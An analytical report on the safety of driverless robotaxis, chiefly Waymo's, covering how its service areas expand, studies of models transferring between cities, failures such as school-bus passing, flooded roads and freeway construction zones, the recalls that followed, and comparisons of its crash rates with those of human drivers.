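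The last stage before a public launch is now so short that Waymo must be relying on its record elsewhere. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a fleet has to drive about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Waymo's cars average about 145 miles a day, so a hundred of them would need almost nine months. To drive that far in the two months between Denver's first driverless rides and its public launch, Waymo would have needed nearly 500 cars there, out of roughly 3,800 nationwide. Waymo therefore assumed that safe driving in Phoenix or Los Angeles is evidence of safe driving in Denver. California's regulators accept a version of this assumption, since their new rules let companies count some test miles from other places if the operational design domain there was comparable, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

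### Snow, rain and the other side of the road

Waymo has mostly expanded into cities that resemble the ones it already served. Of the 15 cities with public service at the end of October 2026, only Denver has long, snowy winters. Snow hides lane lines and kerbs, and ice can make stopping distances several times longer. Waymo has tested in snow with specialists at the wheel. But it opened its Denver service in early September, before the snow season, so the launch is no evidence that its cars can handle a winter there.

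The record on rain is better. Waymo's California permit once covered only light rain but now covers all rain, and the company carries passengers in Miami and Houston, which both have violent storms. But the weather entry in a permit covers rain, not standing water. NeuronFeed's *Waymo expands driverless rides to San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver* mentions that some Waymo cars have driven into flooded roads.

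It is harder to judge how well the driving generalises to the left side of the road. Waymo's cars have driven in seven Tokyo wards since April 2025 with a local taxi company's drivers on board, and the partners aim to start driverless service in 2027 (News On Japan, *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*). Even a January launch would come 21 months after testing began, roughly twice as long as in recent American cities. But the slower pace doesn't show how much trouble the software has with driving on the left, because Tokyo's streets are also much narrower than American ones (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027*) and the launch date depends on Japanese regulators as well as further testing (环球网, 2026, *Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务*). London offers even less evidence, since it had no driverless service by mid-September 2026.

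Baidu's geofences started small and grew quickly. In August 2022 it received permits for paid driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. The Wuhan permit covered 13 square kilometres and allowed rides only from nine to five. By Baidu's account, its service in the city covered more than 3,000 square kilometres two years later. Chinese local governments decide which roads to open, so the first boundary probably reflected official caution as well as the limits of the software. When Baidu took its cars to Hong Kong, where traffic keeps left, it started with a person in the driver's seat.

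### Training in one city and testing in another

Researchers need only recordings from more than one city to study transfer, so permits and customers don't affect the results. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a test of SparseDrive, a published model that was trained only on Boston and then planned paths in three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The average distance between its path and the human driver's rose from 0.61 metres in Boston to 1.06–1.32 metres in Singapore, and its collision rate rose from 0.01% to 0.10–0.51%. Letting the model keep adjusting itself during the test recovered 10–36% of the lost accuracy.

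Some of this loss may come from the new streets rather than the change of city. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in a standard benchmark lay within four metres of a training scene. They retrained several models so that the test streets were new but the cities were the same. On scenes that neither version had trained on, the three models with sensors lost between 3.4 and 6.1 points out of 100. For two of them, the share of scenes scoring zero roughly doubled, in one case from 5.4% to 10.6%. In a separate test on recordings from Boston and Singapore, SparseDrive's collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79% on unfamiliar streets in the same two cities. This rise is at least as large as the one between Boston and Singapore.

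The models had memorised places. Those trained on the original data drew roads that no camera could see, and they drove no better than the retrained models at places their training drives had not passed. When Poh and colleagues removed all the Pittsburgh data from training, two models' scores fell by about 11 points there and by less than one point in the other cities. An earlier study by Löwens, Funke and Condurache, *Driving on Memory*, found no such drop, but it used a different model and scenes partly redrawn by computer. Nobody has yet established which difference explains the disagreement.

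Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, ran closed-loop tests in a simulator. A network trained on 3,200 Boston scenarios reached its destination in 42% of Singapore scenarios. One trained on the same number of Singapore scenarios did so in only 55%, so most of the Boston-trained network's failures had little to do with the change of city. Both networks were weak, as one would expect from so little data.

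The team then trained the Boston network further by self-play on a map of Singapore. The network received local speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of anyone driving there. Its success rate rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on how the team balanced success against human-like driving. The share of runs in which the car left the road fell from 36% to about 1%. The same kind of practice on Boston's map helped much less. The method also worked for a network trained in Singapore and moved to Boston, where it had at first kept to the left and hit an oncoming car head-on. However, the simulator supplied the positions of other road users, and Wang and colleagues warn that a network can't learn local driving customs from a map.

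In both studies, much of the knowledge that failed to transfer was about the road layout, which a detailed map supplies. Waymo maps each city before it launches there, so its cars don't face the problem that Poh and colleagues set their models. Waymo also has far more training data than these researchers. Its expansion is therefore strong evidence that a large network with a good map transfers well between American cities, but weaker evidence that the network would transfer well without the map. Wayve's supervised drives in unmapped cities are more relevant to that question.

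### What a boundary can mean

If the law is what keeps a company out of an area, service should start soon after the law changes, as happened in Los Angeles. The DMV approved Waymo's larger domain on 11 January 2024 (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0002*, 2024). The California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees passenger services, agreed on 1 March (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002*, 2024), and the public was riding two weeks later.

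Waymo probably would not have been ready to open in San Diego much sooner, even if California had approved it earlier. The second approval came on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the first, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), and public rides began about three weeks later. Waymo opened Denver and Tampa on the same day as San Diego, and neither needed California's approval. The same approval covered Sacramento, which still had no public service at the end of October, so something other than the law was keeping Waymo out. Its cars could probably drive there, since Sacramento has wide streets and hardly any snow.

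Missing proof better explains a geofence when a company first tests in an area with specialists and then opens it without major changes to the cars. Waymo applies twelve acceptance criteria before it enters a new area, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025). The expansion of late October 2026 included Torrance, a suburb of Los Angeles, and Waymo (2026) allowed only a week to expand in all five markets. The software can hardly have learned to drive in Torrance during that week, so the old boundary must have reflected unfinished checks or a business decision, such as one based on how many cars Waymo had available. Outsiders often can't tell which, because companies don't publish their test results for each area or their forecasts of demand.

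The best evidence that self-driving cars cannot handle a type of road is a company withdrawing them from it after failures. Waymo paused freeway driving from May to July 2026 after its cars drove into closed construction zones several times, Holt reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). The cars returned with new software for closures and roadworks, but on 5 November three of Waymo's cars drove into another construction zone. Six days later the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

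Waymo then also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the ban did not apply. Apart from protecting its reputation, it had no obvious commercial reason to give up faster trips. Most likely, Waymo no longer trusted its software around freeway roadworks. It has gone back to testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. This doesn't mean that its cars can't drive on freeways in general, since they had done so for months, and Waymo says the November construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

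The withdrawal also shows that a written domain can be too broad. In August Waymo's statement still covered every type of road at every speed limit, and by November the DMV considered its freeway driving an "imminent hazard". A boundary can therefore exclude streets the cars could handle, as in Torrance, and include situations they can't. Companies and regulators define the domain by place, speed and weather, but these failures came from a particular situation, roadworks, which the cars can still meet on city streets.

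## How deployed robotaxis fail in unusual situations

Driverless cars that carry the public have handled roadworks badly, driven into flood water, passed stopped school buses and blocked junctions during a power cut. More examples of a hazard would probably help if the software did not recognise it, but more miles of data might make little difference if the software recognised the hazard and chose the wrong response, or if an update broke something that used to work.

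Recall filings help separate these causes. American law requires a company that finds a safety defect to notify NHTSA and describe the defect, even if a software update has already fixed it. Because companies write the filings themselves, the filings are more useful for learning how a failure happened than for judging how serious or common it was.

### Flood water and school buses

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo wrote, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down but kept driving. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might do the same on other fast roads.

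A planner that picks the action with the lowest expected penalty can drive into deep water even when the car detects the water correctly. Suppose it estimates a 5% chance that the water is too deep, with a penalty of 1,000 for driving into deep water and 60 for stopping in a lane where another car might hit it from behind. Driving on has an expected penalty of 50, so the car drives on. If engineers double the penalty for deep water, the expected penalty rises to 100 and the car stops. A better estimate of the depth would also have helped Waymo's car. Waymo has not published the calculation the car made.

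On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. When it filed the recall in May, it was still working on a permanent remedy, and NHTSA reminded the company that it had to submit a description of it.

The school bus failures of autumn 2025 also involved a hazard that the cars had detected. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to the software release of 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove past to clear the path while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its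 stop arm out.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October when they investigated a rise in such events. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. Michigan Public (2025) quotes a letter from the Austin school district about a car that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

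Engineers call this kind of fault a regression, meaning that an update made the software worse at something it had done before. Waymo had driven more than 100 million driverless miles by that September, but those miles could not have revealed the fault, because the software that caused it was new. Koopman raised this problem with adding up miles across updates. The fault came from combining the new prediction method, which may well have been better in general, with the usually sensible practice of not blocking a bus.

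### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered a planned construction zone on the freeway. Five more did so on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these six cases to the cars failing to recognise the signs. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

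On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing the next lane and entered active construction lanes. A passenger told reporters that the car "started freaking out" near a point where several lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both, but did not say which applied to each car. If a truck was merging from the other side, for example, the software might have recognised every cone and still treated the gap between them as safer.

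Seven cars could make the same mistake in one day because they ran the same software. In December 2023 two Waymo cars had hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted the pickup's path. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but a fleet can repeat an error until someone at the company notices. There are therefore more incidents than separate faults, although each incident still puts people in danger.

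Waymo recalled 3,871 cars and finished updating their software on 29 June. The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones and give them priority over other freeway hazards. It also made a car slow down if it detected that it might already be in a construction zone. Waymo improved how it keeps cars away from planned roadworks and gave remote assistants more ways to help cars that entered them. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and public freeway rides resumed about a month later.

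### Police officers and rolling roadblocks

In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall.

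The car had apparently read the officer's directions correctly, so this problem differs slightly from failing to read a gesture. An instruction to wait still applies when a passing truck hides the officer. Remembering that instruction, unlike tracking a hidden cyclist, requires some idea of what would cancel it, such as a new signal from the officer.

In the same month, a Waymo tried to pass a group of California Highway Patrol cars on Highway 280 in San Francisco, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The officers were running a traffic break, or rolling roadblock, in which one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, often to make room for clearing debris or a crash ahead. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the Waymo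 briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls first encountering a traffic break after moving to California. Hogan did not know what it was, but slowed down and stayed behind the police. Waymo's software, with 300 million miles of experience, did not handle one sensibly. This is the same kind of contrast as Marcus's parade example, and it is some of the best evidence for the sceptics. But it is only one incident, and Waymo has not disclosed how many traffic breaks its cars have handled correctly.

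### A power cut that stopped many cars

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions across the city, some long enough to block traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo says its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was smaller. During the power cut, so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and the cars waited where they were.

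A small increase in how often cars request help can leave many of them stopped and waiting for it. Suppose 600 cars each reach a dark traffic light every two minutes while they are moving, and the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If the cars request help at one light in ten, they make 30 requests a minute and the staff can keep up. If they request it at one in five, they make 60 a minute and a queue forms. The queue stops growing when about 200 cars are waiting, because the 400 still moving make only 40 requests a minute.

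A calculation that assumed that each car needs help independently of the others would miss the possibility that a power cut makes many cars need help at once. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with less hesitation. Testing that change properly would require another large power cut.

### A car that moved after a crash

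The most serious of these failures involved a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, so it drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

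Pulling over was the worst thing the car could have done here, though it is often the right response to a minor collision because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Almost any human driver who had just hit someone would stay put until they knew where that person was. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, the car stopped almost at once and moved to the kerb only after a remote assistant had called 911.

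Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after a crash like the one in San Francisco. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven only about 5 million driverless miles at the time. Waymo's fleet now drives 10 million miles in less than three weeks, so testing now has to include events this rare.

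Cruise's conduct after the crash made the consequences much worse. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the DMV accused the company of withholding video of the car dragging the woman. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false crash report, which left out the dragging.

### Whether the school bus repair lasted

Waymo told the Austin school district in a letter on 5 November 2025 that software updates were in place. Cameras on the district's buses recorded 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The district's lawyer, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, pointed out that five of them came after the letter. The fix did not reach every car until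 17 November, so those five do not prove that it failed. The August update may not explain all 19 violations, since Waymo linked only 12 citations to it.

A violation on 1 December is harder to excuse. The district cited it as evidence that the changes had not solved the problem, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but kept its cars on the road. It said its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers did, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

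*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports another on 25 March.

The best documented of these later cases had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January, a Waymo met an oncoming school bus that had stopped on a five-lane road in Austin. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

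In the autumn, the software detected the bus but ranked its options wrongly. In January, it stopped correctly but needed help to tell whether the bus's signals were active, and a person gave it the wrong answer. The repair may therefore have fixed the ranking while the cars still had trouble recognising a bus's signals. Even so, the result was the same for parents and regulators. Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall did not fully address the problem.

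Waymo had already worked with the district in December to record the buses' lights in various patterns and conditions, according to its statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. This suggests that Waymo considered its existing recordings inadequate in some way. The NTSB's preliminary report does not include any results from that work. The January incident is not a fair test of the new data, because a month is probably too short to retrain, check and release the software.

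On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

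NHTSA's statement that a majority of the incidents came after Waymo's update shows that they did not stop, but not whether they became rarer. The school year had been under way for about three months when Waymo finished the update, and schools were then open for about nine months before the query began. If the monthly rate had stayed the same, about three quarters of the incidents would have come after the update. If 55% did, the rate fell by about 60%, and if 90% did, it tripled. The fleet was also driving more miles by 2026, so the rate per mile improved more, or worsened less, than the monthly rate.

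Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no school bus citations since March, a statement also reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* (St-Pierre, 2026). Excluding the summer holiday, that would be roughly five months of school, which is encouraging. But a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first known case in September 2025.

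### Whether the freeway repair lasted

The freeway repair did much worse. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more times on 9 November, according to Rivers' account of the new recall. California imposed its freeway ban on 11 November partly because the three cars had entered roadworks on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV's spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and said that the attempt to pass the traffic break had contributed to the decision.

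Waymo replied that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It had already stopped its freeway rides nationwide when it filed a second freeway recall on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. It attributed the problem to "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy.

The cars entered closed lanes 13 times in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 times in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Allowing for the larger fleet in the autumn, the daily rate per car fell by only about 30%. The rate per freeway mile may have fallen further, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, but it has not published the mileage needed to check. The update was designed to fix this problem, so even a much larger improvement would have been disappointing.

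Repairs that made the news are a biased sample, because the public hears little about the ones that worked. After two of its cars hit the towed pickup in 2023, Waymo updated its software within weeks and recalled 444 cars. None of its four recalls between May and November 2026 concerned a towed vehicle. That is weak evidence that the repair lasted, since pickups are rarely towed backwards at an angle and a car could go a long time without meeting another.

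### Missing data, poor judgment or a bad update

Most of these situations are not rare for human drivers. People who drive near schools in term time regularly meet stopped buses. The national association of state school transport directors estimates from bus drivers' counts that Americans pass stopped school buses illegally about 40 million times a year, or roughly once every 80,000 miles of driving. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo may therefore be right that its cars outperform human drivers around school buses, but its recall filing does not include the human rates that its safety board considered.

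Roadworks are just as familiar. Floods and failed traffic lights are less common, but most drivers know what to do. Some still drive into floodwater, and more than half of flood drownings in the United States happen this way. Only the Cruise crash was so unusual that most people will never experience anything like it.

| Failure | Familiar to human drivers? | Likely cause | Repair by the end of November 2026 |
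|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, April 2026 | uncommon, but a known danger | poor judgment after correct detection | interim limits on where and when cars drive |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | routine | an update set off a badly ranked priority | may have held |
| School bus, January 2026 | routine | uncertain recognition and a wrong human answer | no citations since March, by Waymo's account |
| Closed freeway lanes | routine | poor recognition, poor judgment or both | failed |
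| Hidden police officer | occasional | poor judgment about how long an instruction lasts | too recent to assess |
| Traffic break | rare outside California | probably missing data, with no sensible fallback | cars kept off freeways |
| San Francisco power cut | rare at that scale | too few staff for simultaneous requests | untested by another large power cut |
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | extremely rare | wrong detection followed by a fixed rule | Cruise has closed |

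Missing data is the leading explanation for only one of the eight failures, although it may have contributed to several others. The simplest version of the stall argument, that cars fail because they meet things absent from their training data, therefore fits these failures poorly. The argument fits better when it includes Marcus and Cummings's further claim that the software lacks judgment, since in several cases the software had much of the information it needed and still responded badly.

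The engineering around the network also has a mixed record. Cruise's rule about pulling over made an injury much worse after a detection error, and Waymo's rule about blocking priority vehicles contributed to the school bus violations. Both rules were sensible precautions that became dangerous in situations the engineers had not considered. Remote assistance also failed, once because a person gave a wrong answer and once because too many cars needed help at the same time. More safeguards do not automatically make a car safer, because each one can interact with the others.

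For now, the freeway closures support the sceptics rather than Karpathy on whether repairs last. The school bus cases are less clear, because the later case that investigators have described involved a new fault. Waymo has also not explained the autumn freeway cases in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether its June update missed the original fault or the cars had developed another one.

Even the freeway failures were rare per mile driven. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times in 40 days. At 50 million miles every three months, the fleet drove about 22 million miles in that time, so there was one entry per 2 million miles. If 25% of those miles were on freeways, there was one entry per 500,000 freeway miles. Human drivers have a reported crash about that often, and none of Waymo's 11 entries led to a collision. California still banned the cars from its freeways, because a car entering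 a closed lane at high speed could kill a road crew and Waymo had already said it had fixed the problem. This supports Koopman's prediction that society will judge robotaxis by individual incidents as well as by averages.

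## Whether robotaxis crash less than people

Waymo's cars have misread cones and school buses, but over the same years they crashed much less often than human drivers. The company keeps a running comparison on its website, which covers 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares all of Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that human drivers would probably have had over the same distance in the same areas.

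| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes predicted for human drivers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 182 | about 1,023 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 79 | about 436 |

These are reductions of 95%, 82% and 82%. The first is the least precise because it is based on about three crashes. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also takes this category from police reports and doesn't count a case until it obtains the report. Three additional serious cases would lower the reduction to 90%.

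The advantage has held up as the fleet has grown. In March, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 92%, 82% and 83% for the same three outcomes over about 170 million miles.

### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of miles driven, both from the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. The comparison therefore doesn't cover freeways, which California barred the cars from in November.

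They then count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. When a Waymo collides with a pickup, only the Waymo is added to the company's total, so the comparable human rate is 3.3.

Waymo next adjusts the human injury rate for crashes that drivers don't report to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment to the benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments.

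Finally, the researchers give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. This matters a lot in San Francisco, where the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.56.

### What other researchers found

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. Many described trivial contacts, so they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard, even with doubtful cases included. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes over 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared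 with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The two analyses give different results for San Francisco. Waymo's injury reduction there is 90%, the largest among its three biggest markets, while Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes of all severities. Part of the difference arises because California police under-record crashes that only damage property (Waymo, 2025), which makes human drivers look safer than they are. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS figures give a reduction of about 76%.

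The human crash rate also depends on the area chosen. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, and found a rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is five times that. Correcting for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, so most of the remaining difference must come from weighting the benchmark towards the busy streets where Waymo drives. Those streets are more dangerous, but outsiders have good reason to treat the exact percentage with caution.

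Waymo's injury crash rate is 55% lower than the human rate even in a comparison deliberately harsh on Waymo. This comparison includes all of Waymo's injury crashes, even those nobody would have reported, and uses the uncorrected IIHS rate of 1.49 for human drivers across whole urban regions. The years and cities don't match exactly, but it would take a much larger error to erase the difference.

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo also published their method and results in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles. A separate study with the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous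 Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) also reports. These were claims by other people against the car's insurer, so they indicate how often the car was to blame better than a crash count does.

Insurers are not yet ready to base prices on this evidence. Their trade association, NAMIC, wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

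### Which crashes the cars avoid

Waymo's breakdown of injury crashes shows where the gain comes from.

| Type of injury crash | Predicted for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
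| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided would have happened at intersections. Almost half of the injury crashes they still have are rear-end crashes, and in most of those another vehicle probably ran into the Waymo. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead twice in 50 million miles, while human drivers would have done so about 22 times. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, compared with about 22 times expected for human-driven cars, but that difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

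Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern across all the companies that report to NHTSA. Jang had no mileage data for most of them, so the study compares only the mix of crash types. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half the share among human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was struck about eight times as often as it struck another vehicle. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

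Most of this gain probably comes from attentiveness rather than skill in unusual situations. People who run red lights or drive into trees are usually drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone, not facing something unfamiliar. Software that watches in every direction and keeps to the speed limit can prevent such crashes without being good at handling new situations. Teoh gives much the same explanation in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), noting that the cars don't get distracted or drunk and have never run off the road into trees.

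In Jang's data on sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, the driverless car was standing still in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for cars with human drivers. It may have stopped because it detected danger or because it couldn't interpret the situation, but the reports don't show which. By stopping, the driverless car seems to become the one that gets hit, usually at low speed.

### What the record shows about deaths

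Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it considers the mileage too small. The IIHS data allow a rough one. Human drivers in the study areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways:

4,895 ÷ 222,000 million miles ≈ 0.022 per million miles

0.022 × 271.3 million miles ≈ 6 fatal crashes

The national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used would predict only about three deaths. That rate includes freeways and counts deaths rather than vehicles involved, so a two-car collision that kills one person counts once instead of twice. Six is the better figure to compare with Waymo's count.

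People have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed the rider. There can't have been many more than three fatal crashes in total, because every fatal crash also counts as a crash causing serious injury or death.

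Three fatal crashes, when human drivers would be expected to have six over the same distance, would be encouraging but weak evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly. If the cars were as deadly as human drivers, they would still have three or fewer about 15% of the time, and two or fewer about 6% of the time. The fleet adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so by the end of 2026 the expected number at the human rate would be about eight. If Waymo's total were still three, the evidence would be stronger, because cars as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer only about 4% of the time.

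The serious-injury record gives some reason to expect fewer deaths, since many of the same mistakes cause both serious injuries and deaths. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But anything the company's engineers overlooked would also be missing from the simulation.

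### Objections to the comparison

Quartz reports that critics quoted by the Los Angeles Times want more independent evaluation because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report crashes and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. The IIHS study shows that outsiders can do this and reach a similar conclusion. They still depend on Waymo for the mileage and for the written description of each crash, which can mislead. When Jang had a language model read these descriptions, it identified the driverless car as the striker in only seven of the 26 crashes where the damage showed that the car was the striker.

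Critics also complain that the average driver sets too low a standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low" in its headline on the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues accept that a car is not necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than people do, since the human rate includes drunk and aggressive drivers. Waymo answers that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. To match Waymo's injury rate, such drivers would need less than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver. Some careful people may manage that, although their rate would also include crashes in which other drivers hit them.

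Professional drivers would be a useful comparison for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to the state at the time. Waymo says no public data support such a comparison for a wide range of outcomes.

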